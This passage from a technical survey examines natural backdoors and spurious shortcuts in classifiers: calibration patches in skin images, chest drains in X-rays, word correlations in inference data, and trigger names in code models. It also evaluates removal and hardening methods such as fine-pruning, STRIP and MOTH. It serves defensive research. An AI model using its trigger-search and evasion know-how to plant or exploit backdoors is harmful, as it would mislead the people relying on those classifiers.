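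The plane explains little, because pictures with any fixed patch lie on one, whatever made the model respond. The claim about random runs also fits poorly with triggers that work on many separately trained models. Wang and colleagues' remedy, which resets the suspicious neurons during training, reduced the success rate of planted triggers about 55-fold on average but that of natural ones only 1.75-fold. This suggests that linear neurons contribute little, if anything, to natural backdoors. The accounts can still be combined, since the data may supply a pattern and the training run may determine how heavily the model relies on it.

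### Testing the explanations

Each explanation predicts different results for four tests. The table gives the expected results, and real triggers can have more than one cause.

| Explanation | Appearance of the trigger | On independently trained models | In the training set | After retraining on changed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real feature | Part of the target object | Works, even if their data come from another source | On the object itself | Remains unless the object goes too |
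| Spurious object or context | Recognisable, but not the object | Works if their data share the correlation | Common in the target class, rare elsewhere | Weakens |
| Low-level regularity | Noise, colour or texture | Works on the same data, best with similar designs | Measurable, but hard to see | Weakens if the change removes the regularity |
| Quirk of one run | Usually noise | Fails | No match | Disappears even if the data stay the same |

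Looking at the trigger is the easiest test, but people who know the target class can easily see what they expect. It is better to show the trigger to people who don't know the target class and ask them to pick from the list of classes. If most of them pick the target class, the trigger probably contains a real feature of the target object or something that often appears with it.

The second test is most informative when the tester changes one thing at a time, starting with models that differ only in their random starting weights, then trying another architecture, and then a model trained on data from another source. The tester should also run a random patch of the same size through the same tests as a control. A trigger that fails on new runs is probably a quirk of the original run, but Crawford and colleagues warn that their method assumes runs of the same design learn much the same thing.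 If the runs vary a lot, the trigger may rely on a real regularity that only some of them learned.

If searching the training set by internal features or attribute scores turns up matching content, the tester compares how often that content appears in the target class and in the other classes. The content must also still be in the images after preprocessing. Photographs of cartons often have a web address or timestamp in the bottom right corner, but *Disentangled Explanations* says models are unlikely to use these because standard processing crops out the corners.

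Word counts in the training data can also rule out simple explanations. Chen and colleagues found that the name "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice" is one trigger for a model that detects faulty code. In the training data, "TYPE" appears in 2,867 programs, "Token" in two and "Choice" in none, so the model can't have learned from this dataset that "Choice" goes with sound code. If that part of the name matters, its effect must come from the model's earlier training or from a resemblance to other words.

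Retraining is the strongest test because it changes the suspected cause. The tester can remove the suspected content from the target class or add it equally often to the other classes. Retraining can stop a trigger from working even when the data stays the same, so the tester also needs a second set of models retrained on the unchanged data. If the trigger fails on both sets, the result doesn't show that the content caused the response. Each set should contain several models, and the tester should search each model for new triggers as well as test the old one.

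### The skin patches, test by test

Suppose a search on a skin classifier finds that adding a coloured ellipse near the edge of the picture changes the output from "malignant" to "benign". The ellipse looks like a calibration chart, which is not part of a lesion, so it is unlikely to be a real feature. It is also unlikely to be a quirk, because Nauta and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same reliance on patches in other classifiers. The S²COPE study later produced the same error by inserting patches.

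None of the 2,506 malignant pictures in the training set has a patch, though about 1,030 would if patches were unrelated to the diagnosis. The model could therefore have learned that a picture with a patch is not malignant, so Nauta and colleagues tested whether it had.

The researchers replaced the patches in benign test pictures with artificial skin, using a network that fills in missing parts of an image, and inserted patches into malignant ones. They discarded malignant pictures in which the patch covered part of the lesion, leaving 361 of 492. As a control, they filled in random ellipses in pictures without patches, to check whether the artificial skin itself changed the classifier's predictions. The classifier relied partly on the patches to recognise benign lesions, and inserting patches into malignant pictures significantly increased the number of misdiagnoses.

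Nauta and colleagues then replaced the patches in the training pictures with artificial skin and trained the classifier again. They report that this neutralised the shortcut. They had started from a network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted only its final layers. The network therefore learned to detect coloured ellipses in the earlier training, but it had to learn to link them with "benign" from the skin pictures.

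Other results would have left the cause unclear. If retraining had only halved the response, the remaining half could have come from traces of the patches or from something that accompanies them, such as the lighting in one clinic. Nauta and colleagues enlarged their outlines to avoid leaving such traces, because the outlines didn't always cover a whole patch. Only benign pictures had patches to replace, so the model may also learn that artificial skin means "benign" unless the tester fills in similar areas in malignant pictures.

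The reason the models respond to the mostly blue patches that Tao and colleagues found is still unclear. The patches worked on all three models, so a quirk of one training run is an unlikely explanation. If the classes were again dogs and cats, blue is not an obvious feature of either animal, but it could be common in the backgrounds of the cat pictures or part of an unnoticed colour regularity. Tao and colleagues suspect low-level spurious features. To find out, someone would have to compare the amount of blue in the two classes, retrain on pictures with balanced amounts of blue, and search the new models again.

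## Deciding whether the pattern is undesirable

Knowing what a trigger looks like and why it works doesn't tell a model's owner whether to remove it. A skin classifier that answers "benign" because of a calibration patch can leave a cancer untreated, while a classifier that answers "airplane" because of a wing may be doing its job. The owner can decide by answering five questions in order:

1. Does adding the pattern leave the true label unchanged?
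2. Will the pattern's link with the label hold where people use the model?
3. Can a person or a routine change put the pattern into inputs?
4. What would the errors cost, and whom would they hit?
5. What would removal cost?

If the pattern changes the true label, the model should respond to it, and the owner may not need to do anything more. Otherwise, the owner has to estimate how often the model's response to the pattern will cause errors and decide whether preventing them is worthwhile.

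### Does adding the pattern leave the true label unchanged?

Some classifiers are built to recognise a small pattern. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the data for such tasks "intrinsic backdoored data", because the features that distinguish the classes behave like a trigger. Its example is a model built to report whether a picture contains a backdoor trigger. The model answers "yes" whenever the trigger is present, as a sabotaged model would, but for this task "yes" is correct. The paper's detector, which looks for a class with an unusually large margin, cannot distinguish this model from a sabotaged one.

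The same problem appeared with N-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which a few pixels can be enough for a confident answer. Tuning two of the detector's settings raised its accuracy there to up to 97%. But that was the best result from many settings tried on models whose history was known, so it is little help to someone with one model of unknown history. Asking people to label the altered pictures is easier. If a few added pixels close the gaps in a 3 and make it an 8, the model should change its answer. It shouldn't change its answer because of a dot in the corner, which leaves the digit a 3.

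#### Which words count as spurious

Deciding is harder for text, and researchers disagree about which patterns are undesirable. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position, arguing that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in tasks that require understanding language. With two labels, they require p(y | x_i) = 0.5 for every word x_i. Even "amazing" fails this test in film reviews because it usually appears in positive ones, but a reviewer can also write "not amazing" or use the word sarcastically.

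Real datasets break this rule because people don't write all combinations equally often. Suppose a word would appear equally often with both labels, but writers discard a fraction *r* of the examples in which it appears with the negative label. The positive share of the remaining examples with that word is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − *r*)), or 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* = 0.5, the share is two thirds, and collecting more data in the same way doesn't change it.

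More data does make the imbalance easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues compare the observed share p̂ of a label among the *n* examples containing a word with the share p₀ expected without any bias:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

The inference dataset SNLI has three labels, so p₀ is one third. If a word appears in 1,000 examples and 40% of them are contradictions, z is about 4.5, just short of the threshold of about 5.0 after correcting for testing 28,000 words. With 10,000 examples and the same 40%, z is about 14. Common words such as "for" and "to" are therefore among the strongest violations.

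These imbalances do affect models. When Gardner and colleagues gave an SNLI model a single word as input, the average probability of a class was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for words with a strong statistical link to that class than for words with a weak one. But an owner can't use a standard to pick out defects if nearly every common word fails it. Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on "amazing" is useful if the goal is to classify reviews accurately. They object to it when the goal is to test whether a machine understands language, which the owner of a review classifier rarely needs to know.

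*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes a word's statistical link with a label from its effect on the label. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. In Eisenstein's toy model, a review of pizza is positive with probability (1 + α)/2 and a review of sushi with probability (1 − α)/2. With α = 0.6, 80% of reviews containing "pizza" are positive, although the word has no effect on the true label.

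A word can also affect the true label without predicting it. If "was" and "wasn't" appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, and so do good and bad adjectives, no single word predicts the label, but changing "was" to "wasn't" still reverses the meaning. Word counts therefore cannot show whether a pattern changes the true label, and Eisenstein concludes that any useful definition of "spurious" requires knowledge of the task.

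#### Features that are needed but not sufficient

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, add a distinction that matters for the decision to remove a feature. They use two quantities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the true label, among examples that have both the feature and the label.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither.

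A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so a sentiment classifier should ignore it. In an inference problem, the word "not" is often necessary for the label "contradiction", because removing the word removes the contradiction. It is not sufficient, because many sentences containing "not" contradict nothing. A model should therefore take the word into account without predicting "contradiction" every time it appears.

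The probability of sufficiency is calculated like the attack success rate, but with the true labels instead of the model's answers, so the owner can compare the two. Suppose someone adds "nobody" to 200 hypotheses that follow from their premises. The model then answers "contradiction" for 198 of them, while human readers choose "contradiction" for 120. The model is wrong on at least 78. If a repair made the model ignore "nobody" completely, it would miss most of the 120 real contradictions instead.

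Joshi and colleagues tested what removal does to each kind of feature. Their irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to some hypotheses, mostly neutral ones. Their necessary feature was word overlap between premise and hypothesis. They balanced the training data so that neither feature predicted the label, then gradually erased each one from the model's internal representation. Erasing "!!" had little effect on accuracy, but erasing word overlap caused a large drop on the examples they examined most closely, such as sentence pairs that share most of their words although one doesn't follow from the other. They explain that the model needs word overlap in combination with other features, so erasing it destroys those combinations too.

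Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object to the strict standard on practical grounds. Their example is a training set of four reviews, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. A model can still memorise the word pairs, and would then misread "not very good" because it contains "very good". Balancing the word pairs too would leave nothing to learn from this set. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all information about the label.

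#### Testing the true label

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two tests the owner can use to judge a single pattern. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the label and checks that the model's answer stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse the true label and checks that the answer changes too. The owner needs only the invariance test for an irrelevant pattern, such as a director's name. For a word like "not", the owner needs examples in which it changes the label and others in which it doesn't.

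The choice of examples can change how serious the problem looks. Joshi and colleagues tested the language model RoBERTa-large on pairs of sentences that share most of their words, but where one sentence does not follow from the other. It got 93.6% right when the pairs came from MNLI, an ordinary inference dataset, and 56.2% when they came from HANS, a dataset written to expose models that treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. HANS also contains constructions that are rare in the training data, such as "the senators were helped by the managers", and the model may fail on those for reasons other than the shared words. The safest comparison is to add the pattern to existing inputs, change nothing else, and have people label both versions.

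### Will the link with the label hold where people use the model?

A pattern that doesn't change the true label can still be a good clue to it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if, during training but not during deployment, it adds information about the label beyond what the core features provide. By this definition, the same feature can be spurious when a classifier is deployed in one hospital and useful when it is deployed in another.

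Many researchers use a looser version of the same idea. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, classified 287 papers by their reasons for objecting to a correlation. 44% objected that the correlation would not hold on new data, 36% that it was irrelevant to the task, 28% that it was harmful, and 18% that it was unlike anything a person would use. Some papers gave several reasons. Only 4% used a causal definition. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

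Bell and Wang also point out that researchers rarely specify which new data a correlation should hold on. No correlation holds on all possible data, so requiring it to would make every feature spurious. The owner of a particular model, however, can list the hospitals, cameras or websites that will supply its inputs and check the correlation in each.

#### Chest drains and hospital markers

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. The drain shows up on later X-rays but doesn't cause the condition, so adding one to an X-ray leaves the true label unchanged. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) studies the use of drains as a shortcut for predicting pneumothorax, with training data in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases show a drain, and the reverse for the other cases. If "the reverse" means that 75% of the other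 cases have no drain, the rule "a drain means pneumothorax" is right on 75% of the X-rays without using any information about the lungs. In an emergency department where nobody has received a drain yet, the rule would miss every patient with a collapsed lung.

Hospital markers are a subtler case. Bell and Wang describe a 2018 study in which Zech and colleagues trained a model to detect pneumonia on X-rays from three American hospitals. Heat maps showed that the model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Technicians in different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so its position indicates which hospital the X-ray comes from and therefore how common pneumonia is there.

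This is real information, and a doctor would also consider how common a disease is in their hospital. But it doesn't help identify which patients within a hospital are sick. Suppose two hospitals supply the same number of X-rays, and 30% of patients at one and 2% at the other have pneumonia. A model that uses only the token would rank a random sick patient above a random healthy one 76% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either hospital, the figure would be 50%, which is no better than guessing. An owner should therefore measure accuracy separately for each hospital, because the combined figure can look good even when the model has learned nothing about lungs.

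Changing the network's design is unlikely to solve this. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites Rafferty and Rajan's comparison of network designs across four large X-ray collections, in which no design remained consistently reliable when the source of the images changed. They attribute the failures mainly to the datasets.

#### Using an unstable clue

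Some researchers think it is wasteful to discard a feature just because its link with the label varies. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) uses pictures of digits coloured red or green, and the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. Colour is more informative in training, but its link with the label differs between environments. A model that uses only shape is safe from these differences, but it makes unnecessary errors wherever colour is informative.

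The paper's method keeps both shape and colour. It first labels new pictures by shape alone, then uses these imperfect labels, correcting for their errors, to learn how colour relates to the label in the new place. The paper proves that, given enough unlabelled pictures, the method finds the best possible combination of the two. The proof assumes that shape and colour are independent once the label and the place are known, and that shape is at least slightly informative in the new place.

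This is a good argument against automatically removing every unstable feature. It applies to a hospital that can collect a batch of its own X-rays and adapt the model to them. Adapting the model offers little protection against someone who alters one picture, because the method learns what a colour usually means in a place, and the altered picture doesn't follow that pattern.

Schwartz and Stanovsky defend unstable clues for a different reason. Much of what a text conveys is unstated, so they argue that a model should learn defaults, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift. Their example of a factual default is that Joe Biden is the president of the United States. This was true when they wrote in 2022 but is now false, so a model may need to stop relying on a default that was once useful.

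### Can a person or a routine change put the pattern into inputs?

A trigger does no harm if it never reaches the model. The faint ripples that Tao and colleagues found in clean image models are hard to produce with a camera, but anyone who can edit the file before the model receives it can easily add them. If the trigger is a variable name, anyone who submits code can use it. Placing a sticker on a sign requires access to the sign. A patch that works as a digital file may fail once someone prints it and photographs it in the rain, which the owner can test directly.

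Building a soccer field on a military base so that a model labels the base a school is among the more expensive manipulations. Reese and colleagues invented this case as an illustration and report no measurements for it. The base would still be a military base, so the model's new label would be wrong. Some bases already have a recreation yard, so the same error can occur without anyone intending it.

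Routine changes can also add the pattern unintentionally, and they can affect far more inputs. A clinic might start placing a calibration patch beside every lesion it photographs, or a hospital might adopt another hospital's way of placing the metal token. The share of inputs with the pattern can then rise from almost zero to 100% within a day. The people who make such changes usually don't know that a classifier depends on the detail. The owner therefore has to ask them which procedures and equipment are about to change, since past inputs don't contain that information.

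### What would the errors cost, and whom would they hit?

The chest drain shows why an average error rate is a poor measure of harm. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found drains in most of the X-rays labelled as pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Patients with a drain have already been treated and are in much less danger. Patients with an undetected collapsed lung need the model most, and it performed far worse on them.

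*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* reports that the classifier, a DenseNet-121 trained on the public collection NIH-CXR14, had an AUROC (another name for AUC) of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Guessing would score 0.5. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues later found the same pattern on this collection and on another, CheXpert.

The gap doesn't prove that the classifier relies on drains, because untreated collapses may also be smaller and harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides stronger evidence. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax classifiers perform differently on men and women, and the two sexes also differ in how often their X-rays show a drain. On CheXpert, the difference in performance was significant with the natural distribution of drains (p < 0.001) but not when the researchers balanced the data by drain (p > 0.1). They used only ten random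 splits, so a small difference could remain, but drains seem to explain much of the difference between the sexes.

A model that relies on a chest drain as the main sign of a collapsed lung misses the condition in patients without a drain. Pasting drains onto healthy X-rays would not reveal these errors, because they occur when the drain is absent. The owner of such a model should therefore measure both how often adding the pattern creates a false positive and how often the model misses members of the target class that lack it.

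It can be difficult even to tell which images contain the pattern. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested CLIP-based models, which learn from pairs of images and text, on the 25,596 test images of NIH-CXR14. The available drain annotations cover only positive cases, so the researchers trained another network to label the rest. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* also used a network to find drains. Its AUROC was 0.84 on just 60 test images, so the researchers kept only the images with very high or very low drain scores. Error rates calculated from such labels also reflect the labelling network's mistakes.

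Whether a pattern is undesirable also depends on which kind of error it causes. A skin classifier usually does more harm by missing a cancer than by causing an unnecessary biopsy. The owner should ask the people who act on the model's answers how much harm each kind of error does, and count the two separately.

### What would removal cost?

Suppose a model handles 100,000 inputs a year, and 0.5% of them carry a pattern that raises the error rate by 60 percentage points. The pattern appears on 500 inputs and causes 300 extra errors. The only available repair eliminates these errors but lowers accuracy across all inputs by 2.03 percentage points, which causes 2,030 errors. An owner who weighs all errors equally should therefore not make the repair.

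In general, repair pays if:

f · d · k > a

Here *f* is the share of inputs that carry the pattern, *d* is the error it adds, *k* is the harm of a shortcut error relative to that of an ordinary one, and *a* is the accuracy lost to the repair. If all errors are equally harmful, repair is worthwhile once the pattern appears on more than 2.03/60 of the inputs, or about 3.4%. At a frequency of 0.5%, it is worthwhile if a shortcut error is about seven times as harmful as an ordinary one (2,030/300 is about 6.8). A missed cancer may well be more than seven times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, so the owner of a skin classifier could reasonably repair it.

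The values in the formula need some care:

- A repair that prevents only half of the shortcut errors doubles the break-even frequency to about 6.8%.
- If someone measured *d* only on inputs from outside the target class, then *f* must also leave out the inputs in the target class, because the pattern pushes those towards the right answer.
- Errors that occur because the pattern is missing, as with chest drains, need a separate term.

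The formula also does not account for how the errors are distributed. The 300 shortcut errors all fall on the 500 inputs with the pattern, while the repair would spread its 2,030 errors over all inputs. If the inputs represent patients, the unrepaired model misclassifies an extra 60% of one small group. An owner may find this unacceptable even though repair would increase the total number of errors.

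#### When an adversary chooses the frequency

The 0.5% frequency comes from past inputs and is no longer reliable once someone adds the pattern on purpose, since the pattern appears in 100% of an attacker's own inputs. An attacker who adds it to about 2,900 further inputs a year would bring the total number of shortcut errors to 2,030, the point at which repair is worthwhile even if all errors are equally harmful.

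Many attackers need only one success, such as a country that needs a single wrong label on the right image to hide a base. If each attempt works 60% of the time and the attempts are independent, three attempts give about a 94% chance of at least one success. A separate term for attacks therefore makes more sense. This term is the expected number of attackers, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from one success. These numbers are hard to estimate, but including attackers in *f* would assume that they act at random.

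Removing one trigger may not reduce an attacker's chance of success much if the attacker can easily find another. When Chen and colleagues searched code models, they kept finding new trigger names after banning the earlier ones. Against an adversary, a repair is worthwhile only if the best remaining trigger works less often than the one removed or is harder to put into inputs. The owner can check this by searching the repaired model again.

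#### When removal hurts some groups

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even if the feature adds no information of its own. In the paper's simplest example, the correct output is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the core features, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Training finds the smallest weights that fit this example.

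Without the spurious feature s, the model learns y = 2z₁ and gives z₂ a weight of 0, because z₂ never varied in training. With s, the model can use smaller weights and learns y = z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. The true weight of z₂ is 2, so removing s increases the error if α is 1.5, which is closer to 2 than 0 is, and reduces it if α is −1, which is further away. Khani and Liang prove that the link between the spurious feature and the label is not enough to predict whether removal will help or hurt, so a balanced dataset doesn't guarantee that removal is harmless.

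They tested this by having networks recognise whether celebrities in photographs wear lipstick. One small network received each photograph with a note of whether the person wears earrings, and another received only the photograph. Each had 1,000 labelled examples. The last column shows the first network's accuracy when someone sets the note to whichever value is worse for each photograph.

| Group | Share of photographs | With the note | Without the note | With the worst possible note |
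|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 58.7% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 33.3% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 79.6% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 76.4% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 66.7% |

Removing the note lowered average accuracy by only one point, but accuracy changed much more within some groups. It fell 10.9 points for people with both lipstick and earrings and rose 25.8 points for those with only earrings. The shortcut had helped the groups whose accuracy fell, and removing it shrank the gap between the best and worst groups from 62 points to 26. An owner who cares about the worst-served group would count this removal as a success.

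The last column matters when an adversary can tamper with the photographs. If someone gives a random share *q* of them (from 0 to 1) the worst possible note, the first network's accuracy is 83.5 − 16.8*q* percent. Although the repair slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary data, the repaired network's 82.5% is higher than this once *q* exceeds about 6%.

The experiment on toxic comments shows how removal can reduce one kind of error within a group while increasing another. Khani and Liang replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", with a neutral marker, and average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among comments containing "gay", the model wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones, raising accuracy on them by 19 points, but missed more toxic ones, lowering accuracy on those by 40 points. Part of this drop may come from labelling mistakes, because the people who labelled the data had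 marked statements such as "username is gay" as toxic, and a model that treats them as harmless is scored as wrong.

These experiments don't establish that owners should leave shortcuts in place. The networks learned from only 500 or 1,000 labelled examples, and in another of Khani and Liang's experiments the loss from removal shrank as the training set grew. In the lipstick test, Khani and Liang removed only the note and left the earrings visible in the photographs, so removing a pattern from the picture itself could have a larger or smaller effect. *Slicing Through Bias* provides a counterexample, in which balancing the X-ray data broke the link between drains and diagnosis and reduced a gap between groups.

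Khani and Liang also offer a remedy. They used the network that relies on the note to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a new network without the note on both sets. Its accuracy was 83.2%, so only 0.3 points of the original loss remained, and changing the note could no longer affect it. With a loss that small, removing the note would be worthwhile once someone tampered with about 2% of the photographs. The remedy helped less with toxic comments, where accuracy recovered only to 89.6%.

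Their work also shows a risk of removing shortcuts one at a time. When they withheld hair colour from a network that used both hair colour and earrings, the network relied more on earrings, and its accuracy with the worst possible earrings note fell from 68.5% to 66.7%. The effect is small, but it means that removing one pattern can change the answers to the five questions for another.

### Choosing what to do

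Keeping the pattern is reasonable if it changes the true label, or if its errors do little harm and nobody has a reason to exploit it. The owner should then document it so that later users don't have to rediscover it. A useful record describes the pattern, how large it must be to change the prediction, how often it does so for each class, and where the owner has checked that it is still linked to the label. The record should also list changes that would require a new check, such as a new camera or hospital.

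Restricting the model's use works when the pattern causes trouble only in some settings. A pneumothorax classifier that relies on chest drains could help sort an archive of treated patients, but it should not decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. A model that labels satellite images could be suitable for counting schools for a development agency, since few schools are disguised bases, but unsuitable for finding military sites. Restrictions depend on people following them, so they are weak protection if the model is easy to copy or connect to another system.

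Monitoring suits a pattern that is rare now but could become common through a routine change. It requires a detector for the pattern, which can take little time and computing power to build. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a chest-drain detector that a coding agent designed and trained in 30 minutes on one graphics card. The detector found every drain in its test set and was 97.1% accurate.

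Even a detector that good would badly overstate the frequency of a rare pattern. Since it missed no drains, the 2.9% of images it got wrong were all false alarms. On the 100,000 inputs in the example above, a detector with the same error rate would flag the 500 real cases and at least 2,900 others. The apparent frequency would be about 3.4%, the point at which repair becomes worthwhile, although the true frequency is 0.5%. The owner should have people check a sample of the flagged inputs and correct the estimate before acting on it. Monitoring also does little against an attacker who needs only one success, unless the system holds back flagged inputs until a person has reviewed them.

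Repair makes sense when the expected damage from the pattern outweighs the drawbacks of removing it, including lower accuracy for some groups. If a feature is needed but not sufficient, the model should be taught when it matters, using examples in which the feature appears with different labels. Erasing the feature would replace one kind of error with another.

If no repair is good enough and restrictions would rule out the owner's intended use, the remaining option is to reject the model. A hospital that needs to find untreated collapsed lungs has little use for a classifier that mostly recognises treated ones, even if its average accuracy is high. Before rejecting a model, the owner should run the same tests on the alternative, because another model trained on the same data will probably have learned the same shortcut.

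## Removing the pattern and checking the result

Most tools for removing planted backdoors barely weaken natural ones. Model hardening works better. It retrains the model on inputs that carry newly found triggers but keep their correct labels, so the model's owner doesn't need to know why the triggers work. If the owner can identify the shortcut, such as a bird feeder or a chest drain, changing the data or the training objective is more direct.

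### Why standard removal does little

Fine-pruning, a common removal method, runs clean inputs through the model, deletes the neurons that respond least, and briefly retrains the rest on clean examples. This suits a planted trigger such as a yellow square, because clean pictures don't contain the square and so barely activate the neurons that detect it. But a natural trigger relies on neurons that clean pictures activate all the time, so pruning is unlikely to delete them.

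Tao and colleagues pruned clean CIFAR-10 models, keeping the loss of accuracy below 2%, and then searched the pruned models for new triggers. Patch triggers worked as well as before pruning. Triggers that change a picture's features, as photo filters do, became slightly weaker, with a large drop in only one model.

They report similar results for two newer methods, ANP and NAD, but give no figures. ANP (adversarial neuron pruning) deletes neurons that cause many errors when their weights are slightly changed. NAD (neural attention distillation) fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean examples, then trains the original to match the copy's internal features. But a natural backdoor is learned from clean examples, so more training on them does not push the model to unlearn it. In *Model Orthogonalization*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the smallest trigger between each pair of classes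 in five clean models. After NAD, these triggers were 4.6% smaller on average, so the models were slightly easier to attack.

The comparison with planted backdoors is a little unfair because researchers usually judge a removal method by whether the planted trigger still works, whereas the search on the pruned models could succeed with any trigger. Still, that search is the more useful test for an owner.

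#### Screening inputs at run time

STRIP screens inputs without changing the model. It blends each input with many clean pictures and computes the entropy of the model's predictions, −Σ p log₂ p, where *p* is the probability of each class. The entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability and 1 if two classes have half each. A planted trigger usually still produces its target class after blending, so STRIP rejects inputs with unusually low entropy.

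Tao and colleagues set STRIP's threshold to reject 1% of clean pictures. They counted an ImageNet model as protected if STRIP let through fewer than 20% of triggered pictures. STRIP protected 4 of 20 models against universal patches, 1 against patches for a single source class, and none against triggers that change a picture's features. They explain that natural triggers consist of ordinary features, which blend in with those of clean pictures.

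PatchCleanser is meant to guarantee a correct answer by covering parts of the picture with black masks and checking whether the answer changes. It could guarantee the answer for only 0.20% of the pictures with a natural patch, and for none of the pictures with any of three other kinds of trigger. Tao and colleagues point out that a mask large enough to hide a widespread trigger also hides the object. This explains the failure on widespread triggers better than the failure on patches, unless the pixels altered by the patch were scattered.

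### Model hardening

Tao, Liu and colleagues named their hardening method MOTH. It tries to increase the distance between classes, which they define as the size of the smallest trigger that makes the model assign pictures of class *a* to class *b*. The distance from *b* to *a* can be different. MOTH starts from a finished model and works as follows:

1. Search for one universal trigger per class, and record how far the loss falls for pictures of each source class. A large fall suggests that the two classes are far apart by nature and that training could increase their distance.
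2. Choose a pair of classes. In 70% of rounds this is the pair with the highest score, and in the rest it is a random pair. The score depends mostly on step 1 at first, and later on how much the pair's distance has grown.
3. Use trigger inversion to find a trigger from *a* to *b* and one from *b* to *a* at the same time. If the pair has come up before, start from its previous triggers, which often still work on about half the pictures.
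4. Add each trigger to pictures of its source class, keep the correct labels, and update the model's weights.
5. Record the new distances and return to step 2. Stop when accuracy has fallen by an amount set in advance.

The growth score after *q* rounds with a pair is:

v = Σ (½)^(q−i) · (dᵢ − dᵢ₋₁) / dᵢ₋₁, for i = 1 to q

Here dᵢ is the distance after round *i*, and recent growth counts most. Suppose the distance from bird to horse rises from 40 to 50 to 55. The growth rates are 25% and 10%, and the score is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.225. If the distance from deer to horse rises from 40 to 41 and stays there, that pair's score is only 0.0125. MOTH then spends more time on birds and horses than on deer and horses, which look too similar for their distance to grow much.

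Training on both directions together matters because the two classes share a boundary. Moving the boundary away from deer can bring it closer to airplanes, and the next round may undo the gain. In a test on one CIFAR-10 model, MOTH increased the average distance by 109%, compared with 79% when it trained on one direction at a time. Treating all pairs equally gave a similar increase of 113%, but took four times as long and lowered accuracy by 2.74 points instead of 1.18.

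#### How far hardening can go

Across five clean models, MOTH increased the average distance by 113% and lowered accuracy by 0.91 points. Tao, Liu and colleagues used Neural Cleanse both to produce triggers during hardening and to measure the distances afterwards. This may overstate the improvement, since a different search could find weaknesses that the training never addressed.

They also hardened 32 clean models that the best detector in round 4 of the TrojAI contests had wrongly flagged. The detector then flagged only six. Some of the six had classes that were very hard to separate, such as two traffic signs that differed by a single arrow. Hardening more than doubled the distance between these signs, but it cannot remove the similarity between the classes themselves, so a trigger of about 36 by 36 pixels, smaller than some planted triggers, still worked.

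Hardening also works on planted triggers. In 59 sabotaged TrojAI models, hardening with 5% of the training data cut the triggers' average success rate from almost 100% to about 1%. The best of three other methods left it at 26.75%. An owner can therefore harden a model without first finding out whether a trigger is natural or planted.

#### Choosing the trigger type

MOTH trains on patches. Tao and colleagues replaced its trigger search with their own and hardened one CIFAR-10 model with patches and, separately, with triggers that change the picture's features. They then measured how well six kinds of natural trigger worked.

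| | Original | Hardened with patches | Hardened with feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.07% | 91.04% | 92.02% |
| Patch | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
| Patch that moves | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| Pattern computed for each picture | 21.02% | 9.56% | 13.04% |
| Half of another picture (composite) | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Photo filter | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0.00% |
| Change of style | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |

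Hardening with patches also worked against moving patches and computed patterns, which have the same kind of size limit. If the rates again cover the whole test set, a trigger with no effect would score about 10%, so these two types of trigger had almost stopped working. On the same assumption, the 0% rate for photo filters is suspiciously low and may mean that the search failed to produce a usable filter. It is also unclear whether the researchers searched the hardened models again or reused old triggers. Reusing old triggers would make the hardening look more effective.

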